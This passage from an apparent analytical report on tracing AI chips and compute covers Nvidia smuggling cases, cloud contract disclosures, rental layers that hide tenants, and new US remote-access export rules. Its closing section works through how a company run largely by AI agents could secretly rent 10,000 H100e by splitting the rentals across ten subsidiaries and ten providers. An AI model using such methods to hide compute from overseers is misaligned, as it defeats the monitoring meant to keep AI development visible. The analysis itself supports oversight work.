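Huang explained to the senators that Nvidia at some point "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and its general counsel, Tim Teter, then banned sales to the company. Rizzo's statement could still have been accurate, since inspectors are unlikely to find evidence in boxes they can't open. But it gave outsiders a misleading picture of how much Nvidia had been able to check.

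Customs data gave a better clue, showing that Megaspeed's imports had stopped by late July 2025, well before Nvidia publicly explained the ban. An analyst who saw this would have known that something had changed, but not whether Megaspeed had run out of money, finished its purchases or lost its supplier.

Huang also admitted for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed but had found no proof of smuggling.

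The general admission is fairly strong evidence because it reversed a long-held position and was against Nvidia's interest, but it did not include a number of chips. Huang's account of Megaspeed deserves more caution because Nvidia's general counsel had given contradictory testimony the day before, The Korea Times reports. Nvidia's internal records may eventually settle some of this. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve them, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

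### The inquiries into Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, its agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department disclosed this history in a joint statement in mid-November 2026, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reports.

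The handover is in dispute. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) cites a Times report that Commerce stopped its own inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, citing the approval of a senior Commerce official. Commerce officials said the senior official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex. The rule cites a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The rule does not state that any diversion took place, so a listing is weaker evidence than an indictment, let alone a conviction.

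In early December 2026, the American criminal investigation was still open and prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed. Singapore was also investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal inquiry.

### Two cases in court

#### Supermicro servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert US-assembled AI servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Liaw co-founded Supermicro, and Sun was a contractor linked to the company.

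Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) values the scheme at $2.5 billion and reports that Liaw denies the charges.

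Sun pleaded guilty to a smuggling conspiracy, which makes this case much stronger evidence of diversion than anything public about Megaspeed. The plea does not prove the case against Liaw. It also does not show that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China, because the value of a scheme can include equipment that never got there.

#### The Singapore servers

Singapore police say that three executives of the Aperia Group told server suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to Сизов (2026), in *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia*. Prosecutors have not accused the suppliers, Dell, Supermicro and Asus, of wrongdoing. One of the executives, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty.

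*NVIDIA’s “High-End” AI Servers Worth $390 Million Apparently End Up in Malaysia* (Zuhair) reports that the case originally involved $390 million of servers. The case grew in July 2026, when prosecutors charged four companies and police seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges connected with 917 servers. With eight chips each, those servers would contain about 7,300 chips. At $300,000 per server, $390 million would buy 1,300 servers with about 10,400 chips. The 917 servers may or may not be among those in the original case.

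The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. In March 2025, the Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said the authorities did not know whether the servers had gone anywhere else, according to Fortune (2025). The charges are about false statements to suppliers, so prosecutors could win without establishing whether the servers left Malaysia. A conviction would show that the declared user was false, but the real user might still be unknown.

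### What public data showed beforehand

Outsiders with prompt access to customs records could have noticed Megaspeed in autumn 2024, about a year before the Times and Bloomberg published their investigations. The records named a newly created company that had imported about $1 billion of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia in three months. Similar concerns about how much it was buying led US officials to inspect its site in September 2024.

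The financial link to Alibaba took even longer to attract attention. Culper Research, an investment firm betting that Nvidia's share price would fall, pointed it out in May 2026, almost two years after the pledge. The corporate records later confirmed the agreement, but not Culper's larger allegation that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to finance the purchases. The internal documents that Reuters reviewed in December now give that allegation considerable support.

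The Singapore case would have been much harder to find. It involved $390 million, or 0.3 percent of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue, which is far too little to stand out in country totals. Singapore's company-level customs records are not generally for sale. Malaysian import records could have shown the servers arriving, but an analyst would have had no obvious way to know that the buyer had named a false end user to Dell or Supermicro.

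Public data would have been just as little help in tracing the Supermicro scheme. The available US manifests exclude air cargo, and the export data omits the foreign recipient's name. Supermicro's accounts were unlikely to help either, because a customer that spent $2.5 billion over two fiscal years could have stayed below the disclosure threshold, which was about $2.2 billion in the year to June 2025.

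The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian server statistics might include some of these shipments, but it does not identify a company. Public records are most useful when a little-known company imports on a huge scale through a country whose customs data is for sale, and much less useful when a plausible buyer makes a false promise about who will use the servers.

### Documented diversion and the estimates

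Court cases and trade records support a much lower total for smuggled chips than the main estimates do. Where a source gives only a monetary value, the chip counts below assume $30,000 per chip, or $300,000 per eight-chip server.

| Case | Value | Approximate chips | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion | 67,000–83,000 | A guilty plea to conspiracy; the amount that reached China is uncertain |
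| Singapore servers | $390 million | 10,000–13,000 | Charges over false end users; final destination unknown |
| Hao Global | $160 million | More than 7,000 | A plea agreement that describes an initial order, not the number smuggled |
| C4ADS shipments and contracts | $15 million | 500 | Shipments to China and Hong Kong, and Chinese procurement |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | 136,000 | Imports into Southeast Asia; no proven diversion |

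Without Megaspeed, the table totals about 85,000 to 104,000 chips. Some of these may have stayed in Malaysia or never left the seller, so even this total is not a count of proven diversion. It also leaves out other prosecutions. According to 黃, the joint statement on Megaspeed said that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars.

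Grunewald and Fist's 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the evidence then available could not establish whether the trade was modest or very large.

The low end of Epoch AI's later range, 290,000 H100e through 2025, is based on known cases. Higher estimates, up to the range's limit of 1.6 million, depend on judgments about how much smuggling went undetected or how many chips the known cases involved.

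The two estimates are closer than they look because they use different units. If smugglers took 140,000 H100s to China in 2024 and the same number of chips in 2025, all H100s, the total would be 280,000 H100e, just below Epoch AI's range. If all of the 2025 chips were GB200s instead, the total would be about 494,000 H100e, well inside that range. This agreement does not strongly confirm either estimate, since both probably rely on many of the same court cases and news reports.

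The choice of chip also affects how close the court cases come to the low end of 290,000 H100e. If the Supermicro servers contained Blackwells at $50,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, or about 127,000 H100e. The smaller cases would bring the total to about 150,000, or about half the low end. The rest would have to come from other prosecutions and from press investigations, where the evidence is usually weaker.

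Megaspeed's chips could greatly affect the smuggling total. If 50,000 of its Blackwells had gone to China, they would equal more than 40 percent of Epoch AI's low estimate. If all of them were running in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers for Alibaba, they would add nothing to the total, although a Chinese company would still be using them.

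## Cloud contract announcements and commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic, or their suppliers, usually announce large rental contracts themselves, so an analyst knows the tenant and the operator from the start. By contrast, reporters had to piece together Alibaba's payments to Megaspeed from corporate registers and internal documents. The announced amounts are harder to interpret, because a headline figure can cover computing that is years away, in unfinished buildings, under a contract that either side can leave.

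### From an announcement to a working chip

The reported size of a deal can be any of five quantities. The table shows them for the agreements that Anthropic and SpaceX signed in May 2026, based on the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus.

| Quantity | What it measures | Anthropic and SpaceX, June 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Announced value | What the buyer would pay if the contract ran its full length | Nearly $45 billion |
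| Binding commitment | What the buyer must pay even if it uses nothing and leaves as early as it can | At most $7.5 billion |
| Remaining performance obligation (RPO) | Contracted revenue that the seller has not yet earned | Between zero and $7.5 billion |
| Delivered capacity | Chips installed, powered and handed over | About 325,000 GPUs once deliveries were complete |
| Actual use | The work the tenant runs on those chips | Not disclosed |

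Anthropic's computing agreements with SpaceX bound it for about six months, at no more than $1.25 billion a month. In the May version of the prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The June version added an initial three months before either party could give notice. The figure in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is what Anthropic would pay at $1.25 billion a month for about three years.

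The exit clause also affects RPO. Under US accounting rules, a contract that either side can end without a substantial penalty counts only for the period in which neither can end it. Sellers may also leave out contracts with an expected length of a year or less, so SpaceX could have reported none of the $45 billion. A contract that the buyer can't cancel can add its full minimum to RPO before the data center is built.

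The operator earns revenue only as it delivers working capacity, which can take longer than planned. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Even revenue does not measure use. If Anthropic spends less than its agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, so Google's income from Anthropic could hold steady while some of the chips sat idle. Cloud companies rarely publish how heavily a particular customer uses the machines it rents.

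### What the law makes companies reveal

A publicly traded seller has to report its total RPO and roughly when it expects to earn the money, but it does not have to name the customers. Some sellers disclose more than is required. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in commercial RPO, or about $281 billion.

The SEC's Regulation S-K also requires companies to file their material contracts, meaning those important to investors. Contracts made in the ordinary course of business are mostly exempt, and renting out computing is ordinary business for a cloud company. One exception is a contract on which the company's business is "substantially dependent", which must be filed. When filing a contract, a company can black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential.

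SEC staff asked SpaceX in May 2026 whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because it could easily rent the capacity to someone else and because a deal either side could leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement." Elon Musk had written a few days earlier that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The 90-day clause made the $45 billion very uncertain, and it also helped keep the contract out of public view.

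SpaceX has not named Anthropic in its filings since the June prospectus. Its report for the quarter to September 2026 attributes 34.5 percent of revenue, about $5.03 billion, to "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported in October is Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments that quarter. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, and some of that money could have gone elsewhere, but the matching amounts and Bloomberg's report make the identification very likely.

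Public companies that buy computing must describe the important payments their contracts require, but private companies generally do not have to. OpenAI was private when it signed its big contracts of 2025, so the public learned their terms from press releases and suppliers' filings. These disclosure rules do not require either party to say how many chips a contract covers or where they are.

### The main deals of 2025 and 2026

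The OpenAI rows below come mostly from the companies' announcements. The Anthropic values come from its prospectus, and the power and chip figures come from announcements and from inter.capital, an investment website.

| Tenant and supplier | Value | Duration | Power or chips | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oracle | More than $300 billion | About five years | 4.5 GW | Not stated; the separate Abilene campus had about 590 MW in March 2026 |
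| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion in addition to earlier contracts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Amazon | $38 billion, plus $100 billion added in February 2026 | Seven years; eight for the addition | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs; about 2 GW of Trainium | Nvidia GPUs due by the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI, CoreWeave | $11.9 billion, later raised to $22.4 billion | Original contract runs through October 2030 | Not stated | Not stated |
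| Anthropic, Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Up to 1 million TPUs and more than 1 GW, as announced in 2025 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Up to 1 GW | Started November 2026 |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | About 325,000 GPUs in June, since expanded | Full capacity expected in December 2026 |

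The delivered column is nearly empty because companies announce what they have signed far more often than what they have switched on.

The value column mixes minimums with maximums. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it expects to pay SpaceX at most $120.5 billion. After two amendments, the initial periods of the SpaceX agreements end in January and March 2027, and either side can then leave on 90 days' notice. If either gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion from November 2026 to the end of May 2027, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

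A long contract can also make a supplier look more important than it currently is. Sean spreads each minimum evenly over its term and gets $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or about $34 billion in total. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered everything. SpaceX may therefore be Anthropic's largest supplier by spending in early 2027, although Google's contract has the higher total.

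Announced and filed values for the same relationship often differ. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, but its October prospectus gives a minimum of $44.9 billion. The prospectus figure for Google is lower than the one reported earlier, at about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years, compared with $200 billion over five years in a press report. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, cautions that the two Google figures may cover different agreements, so the prospectus doesn't necessarily correct the report. Google's minimum rose to $121.3 billion within a week, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

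### Anthropic's account of its own commitments

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, and amended on November 2 and 10, is the fullest public account of what an AI developer owes for computing. But press reports based on it give totals from $390 billion to $901 billion because they add up different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, October figures |
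| At least $475 billion | All major cloud purchases, October figures |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips, October figures |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, November 10 |

The October totals come from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The latest total, $900.9 billion, is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of it is for computing and supporting infrastructure. Anthropic expects to owe $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, 2026, and a cumulative $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the other $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045.

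Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the quarter to September 2026. At that rate, $900.9 billion in commitments would take almost 23 years to spend. A developer's total commitments are therefore a very poor guide to the computing it has now, and the amount due within a year is a better one.

A large part of the total may never come due. In the November 2 version, $213.8 billion either depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a building, or fell under contracts that one side could already terminate. For example, Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda falls by $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility.

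The $213.8 billion probably understates how much could be canceled. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of it by the end of September 2027. But SpaceX alone would charge about $12.4 billion for June through September 2027, and by then either side could have ended both agreements. Anthropic must have counted at least some of the SpaceX charges as firm commitments or left them out of the total.

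The prospectus also describes computing capacity that Anthropic left out of its table of contractual obligations. Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The cost depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it.

Some of the money behind these commitments comes from the suppliers. Zinner reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to provide up to $15 billion in further financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if conditions including revenue targets are met. As with Nvidia's investments in its customers, this financing makes the orders weaker evidence of outside demand.

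### CoreWeave's customers and backlog

CoreWeave sells to a few very large customers, so its filings are unusually informative about who they are. In its 2025 prospectus, CoreWeave named Microsoft as its largest customer, with 62 percent of revenue in 2024. In a later filing, quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, it named Microsoft and Meta as significant customers and disclosed that OpenAI had agreed in March 2025 to pay it up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. CoreWeave also named OpenAI in a warning to investors that private customers might not be able to pay.

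Customer shares of revenue cover only past sales, so they miss tenants whose capacity is still under construction. OpenAI's contract was worth about six times CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, but OpenAI could not appear in a revenue note until CoreWeave began serving it. Backlog, by contrast, includes future revenue from signed contracts. CoreWeave's rose from $30 billion to $55.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, mainly because of contracts with Meta, OpenAI and the French AI startup Poolside, according to Fortune (2025).

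CoreWeave's backlog includes its RPO plus other amounts it estimates it will earn from committed customers. CoreWeave (2026) reported a backlog of about $104 billion as of June 30, 2026, excluding more than $25 billion of commitments added just afterward. Other figures in the release imply quarterly revenue of about $2.6 billion, so the backlog equaled roughly ten years of sales at that pace.

Most of this capacity was not yet running. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) said it had contracted for more than 3.5 gigawatts of power and had just over 1 gigawatt active. It expected most of the rest to come online by the end of 2027. Estimating CoreWeave's existing chip fleet from its backlog or contracted power would therefore have overstated it several times over.

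### How many chips does $3.1 billion a month rent?

Contract values are easiest to convert into chip counts when one document gives both a price and a quantity. For example, SpaceX's June prospectus lists $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, which is about $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.27 per hour. At the same price, the later rate of $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs.

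The estimate assumes that the added GPUs cost as much as the original ones, but they could well be newer and more expensive. If they rent for twice the June price, the extra $1.85 billion a month pays for about 240,000 of them, bringing the total to 565,000. If Anthropic negotiated a price 25 percent below June's, it pays for about 640,000, bringing the total to 966,000. A reasonable range is therefore 570,000 to 970,000 GPUs.

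SpaceX's own purchases make the top of that range doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's AI unit had the equivalent of 551,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, which would be fewer physical chips if many were Blackwells. If SpaceX is the company in Nvidia's restated revenue table, it bought another $13.6 billion of hardware in the two quarters to April 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's revenue per chip, that would buy 320,000 to 410,000 GB200 chips. SpaceX also trains its own models and rents computing to Google, so it probably couldn't provide Anthropic with 970,000 GPUs without buying more over the summer.

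The price per GPU is not a reliable guide to what Anthropic pays its other suppliers. According to its amended prospectus, short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Dividing Google's minimum by SpaceX's price would therefore underestimate the number of chips, even before allowing for the difference between a TPU and an Nvidia GPU.

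Announced power figures can help check which chips a data center contains. When Anthropic announced the original SpaceX deal, it cited more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs at the Colossus 1 data center. That is about 1,360 watts per GPU, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts of IT power for an H100, so the announcement is consistent with a site that contains mostly Hopper chips.

### The same chips, counted four times

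The 325,000 GPUs in the June agreement can appear in the accounts of three companies. The amounts below assume $30,000 per chip for Nvidia's revenue and $300,000 for a finished server with eight chips. These amounts are rough because the two Colossus sites contain more than one generation of chip.

| Record | Amount | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | About $9.8 billion | When Nvidia delivers the chips |
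| SpaceX's capital spending | About $12.2 billion | When SpaceX buys the servers |
| SpaceX's RPO | Zero to $7.5 billion | After Anthropic signs |
| Anthropic's commitment | Nearly $45 billion | After Anthropic signs |

The rows add up to between $67 billion and $74 billion of apparent AI investment, although the servers cost about $12 billion. SpaceX's capital spending already includes the price of Nvidia's chips. SpaceX's RPO is part of what Anthropic committed to pay, and that payment has to cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit as well as the servers. A server maker between Nvidia and SpaceX would add a fifth entry for the same machines.

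The duplication would be larger if the buyer couldn't cancel the contract. SpaceX's RPO could then include nearly the whole $45 billion, and the four records would total about $112 billion.

It is hard to notice when the same chips are being counted twice, because the records cover different years. Nvidia might report the sale in 2025, while Anthropic's payments could run until 2029. An analyst who wants the number of chips should take it from one record, ideally the one closest to the owner, and use the others to find out who operates and rents them.

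Industry-wide totals contain the same error on a larger scale. Amazon's cloud business reported a backlog of about $578 billion on September 30, 2026. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19 percent of it. Adding Amazon's backlog to Anthropic's commitments counts most of that $110 billion twice.

### Nvidia as a tenant of last resort

Nvidia's $36 billion commitment to rent computing from its AI cloud customers also makes chip purchases harder to trace, because the final user may be unknown when the chips are sold. The cloud companies can stop serving Nvidia at any time to rent the capacity to someone else, and in some cases Nvidia takes a share of the resulting revenue.

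Suppose an AI cloud buys 50,000 chips under such an agreement. Nvidia books the sale at once, but the final user might be a startup, a government, a university or Nvidia itself. An analyst who saw Nvidia among the cloud company's customers and attributed all 50,000 chips to Nvidia could be wrong within months.

The payments have barely begun. In August 2026, Nvidia expected to owe about $6 billion under these agreements in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and $8 billion the year after. If the $36 billion figure falls, the cloud providers may have found other tenants, or Nvidia may have used more of the capacity itself. New agreements would raise the figure and hide both effects.

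Nvidia separately reports another $29 billion of cloud contracts that support its own research, including its open AI models and software for self-driving cars. Nvidia is therefore the intended final user. It has also signed about $20 billion of leases for data centers that it expects to hand over to other companies. A property record for one of those buildings would name Nvidia as the tenant, though another company is likely to move in.

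Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's site in Ohio works differently, because OpenAI's affiliate is the tenant from the start. Nvidia has to pay only if that affiliate defaults in certain ways, and only for defined portions of the rent and electricity. Nvidia's exposure on each construction phase falls over a 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating.

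The $105 billion covers land, power and the building shell rather than computing hardware, so it can't be used to estimate the number of chips. Dividing it by $50,000 per GB200 would give a spurious figure of 2.1 million. The site's 4.25 gigawatts are a better basis for an estimate, especially as Nvidia specifies that they are IT load. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's existing fleet works out to between 0.66 million and 1.15 million H100e per gigawatt. At those rates, the site would hold 2.8 million to 4.9 million H100e.

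Even the top of that range may be too low, because newer chips that do more work per watt should be available by the time the site opens. The site could also grow, since Nvidia has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. Nvidia does not say in its note who will own the chips.

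## How rented computing hides the buyer

Nvidia named OpenAI's affiliate in Ohio because Nvidia was guaranteeing the affiliate's rent. Most tenants go unnamed. An organization that rents computing receives no hardware, so its name need not appear on any hardware invoice, bill of lading or customs form. The company renting out the machines knows who pays the bill, but that customer may be another cloud company that rents the same machines to someone else.

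### Layers between owner and user

| Arrangement | Who knows the tenant | What usually becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rental | The operator | An unnamed share of the operator's revenue, if the tenant is large enough |
| Subletting between cloud companies | The cloud company that deals with the tenant, and perhaps the operator | The contract between the two cloud companies, if it is large |
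| Marketplace | The marketplace, sometimes only as an email address and a means of payment | Prices and available machines |
| Special-purpose company that owns the chips | The company, its lenders and usually the operator | Loan or bond documents, if it borrows from many investors |
| Access to a model | The developer or the cloud company that runs the model | Very little about individual customers |

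In a direct rental, the operator sees the account details, the number of machines and the network addresses that connect to them. It usually can't see what the software is doing, especially if the tenant rents whole machines and manages them itself. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks of GB200 chips for about $100 million from Aivres, the server maker that also supplied Megaspeed. The racks would hold 2,304 chips, or about 5,800 H100e, and the computing was for INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. A customs record of the sale could have listed Aivres and Indosat, but reporters had to identify INF Tech.

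Subletting can make a well-known company look like the final user. In June 2025, Reuters reported, citing people who knew about the deal, that CoreWeave would supply computing to Google, which would sell it on to OpenAI. An analyst with only CoreWeave's customer list would have assumed that Google was using the chips.

Marketplaces let owners and renters trade smaller amounts of computing for shorter periods. On San Francisco Compute's market, for example, a company that has signed a long contract can sell the hours it doesn't need. The original operator may then know only the company that signed the contract.

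A special-purpose company that buys chips and rents them out hides its tenant from anyone searching for chip buyers, but it has to tell its lenders who will pay the rent. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a financing vehicle would raise about $20 billion, buy Nvidia chips for xAI's Colossus 2 data center and rent them to xAI. Borrowing that much involves many people, so the tenant's name is hard to keep secret.

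A customer that pays for access to a model isn't a final user as defined here, but it can still consume a lot of computing. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other technical data, a connection no outsider could have made from public records.

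### Chinese companies renting abroad

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, according to a Wall Street Journal report that June. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data there, trained an AI model, and took the results home. At eight chips per server, the total would have been about 2,400 chips.

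The Chinese developer had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its suppliers tightened their checks there, the data center asked the developer to rent through a Malaysian company instead. The new company had three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Someone searching customs records and the Malaysian company register could have found the data center's servers and the three directors, but neither search would have led to the developer.

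Much larger companies also trained models this way. *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. Alibaba was also reportedly a tenant of Megaspeed. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market.

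The US government apparently didn't have complete information about these rentals either. In August 2026, a US agency was still working out how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model.

#### What the law allowed

US export rules long restricted shipping advanced chips abroad but generally not renting out access to them. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that providing computing power over a network was not a controlled export. It repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). There were exceptions for some military and intelligence work, but an ordinary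 Chinese AI company could generally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

In May 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they operated, had needed a license to receive advanced chips since November 2023 (CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). This requirement gave Chinese companies a strong reason to rent chips that someone else owned.

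The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. If a data center takes on such tenants after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need the license.

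| What the Chinese company does | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Imports advanced chips into China | License required | License required |
| Receives them through a foreign subsidiary | License required | License required |
| Rents a large amount abroad | Generally no license | License required |
| Rents a small amount abroad | Generally no license | Generally no license, if the data center stays below the threshold |
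| Runs shopping or social media recommendations on rented chips | Generally no license | Exempt from the new requirement |

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold, and they would need only 1.1 megawatts of IT power. For GB200s, the threshold is about 300 chips, slightly more than four racks. INF Tech's racks would have had almost eight times the threshold TPP, and the 300 Malaysian servers about three times if they contained H100s.

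An operator can't avoid the rule simply by dividing machines between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and work as one unit. The law firm advises companies to consider commenting on how the rule adds up computing power.

Data centers that already served these tenants at large scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. A large rental by a Chinese company in early December 2026 was therefore not necessarily a violation, although Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

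Some sellers went further than the law required. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites CNBC.

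These measures will probably reduce open renting by Chinese companies, but they could make the remaining tenants harder to trace. A neocloud could now lose its supply of chips by disclosing a Chinese customer, whereas until November it had little legal reason to hide one.

### Could a company secretly rent 10,000 H100e?

Suppose a private American company, run largely by AI agents, wants 10,000 H100e for a year and doesn't want the public to know. It has no ties to China, so the November rule doesn't apply. It first rents everything from one provider.

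At SpaceX's June 2026 price of $5.27 per GPU-hour, renting 10,000 H100e for a year (8,760 hours) would cost roughly $182 million to $462 million. The range is wide because the price covered a mix of chip generations. It would work out to $2.08 per H100e-hour if the GPUs were all GB200s and $5.27 if they were all H100s. A company willing to sign for several years could probably pay less.

The machines would fill about 55 GB200 racks and use 8 megawatts, or 15 megawatts if they were H100s. They could all fit in a small part of an existing data center, so satellite images and building permits would show nothing new.

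Nvidia's filings would not help. If the provider had to buy 55 new racks, they would cost about $200 million, and a direct customer could spend roughly 50 times that in the July 2026 quarter without appearing in the customer note. If the racks went to Malaysia, a customs record might show their arrival, but under the provider's or an intermediary's name.

The provider's accounts are a better place to look. The rent would be only 2 to 4 percent of revenue at CoreWeave, which was bringing in about $10.4 billion a year in mid-2026. At a neocloud with revenue of $1.5 billion, it would exceed 10 percent at either price, so a publicly traded provider would have to list the buyer as an unnamed customer. A one-year contract might never appear in the provider's remaining performance obligations (RPO).

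#### Ten subsidiaries and ten providers

Now suppose the company creates ten subsidiaries, and each rents 1,000 H100e from a different provider. Each subsidiary pays $18 million to $46 million a year, or $1.5 million to $3.8 million a month. Even a fairly small neocloud could have several customers of that size.

If all ten subsidiaries used the same provider, the accounting rule on common control would require the provider to count them together. If each used a different provider, no provider would have more than one to count. The subsidiaries would appear in company registers, and some registers might show a common parent. But an analyst would need a reason to look up those ten names, and even the pledge linking Megaspeed to Alibaba went unnoticed for a long time.

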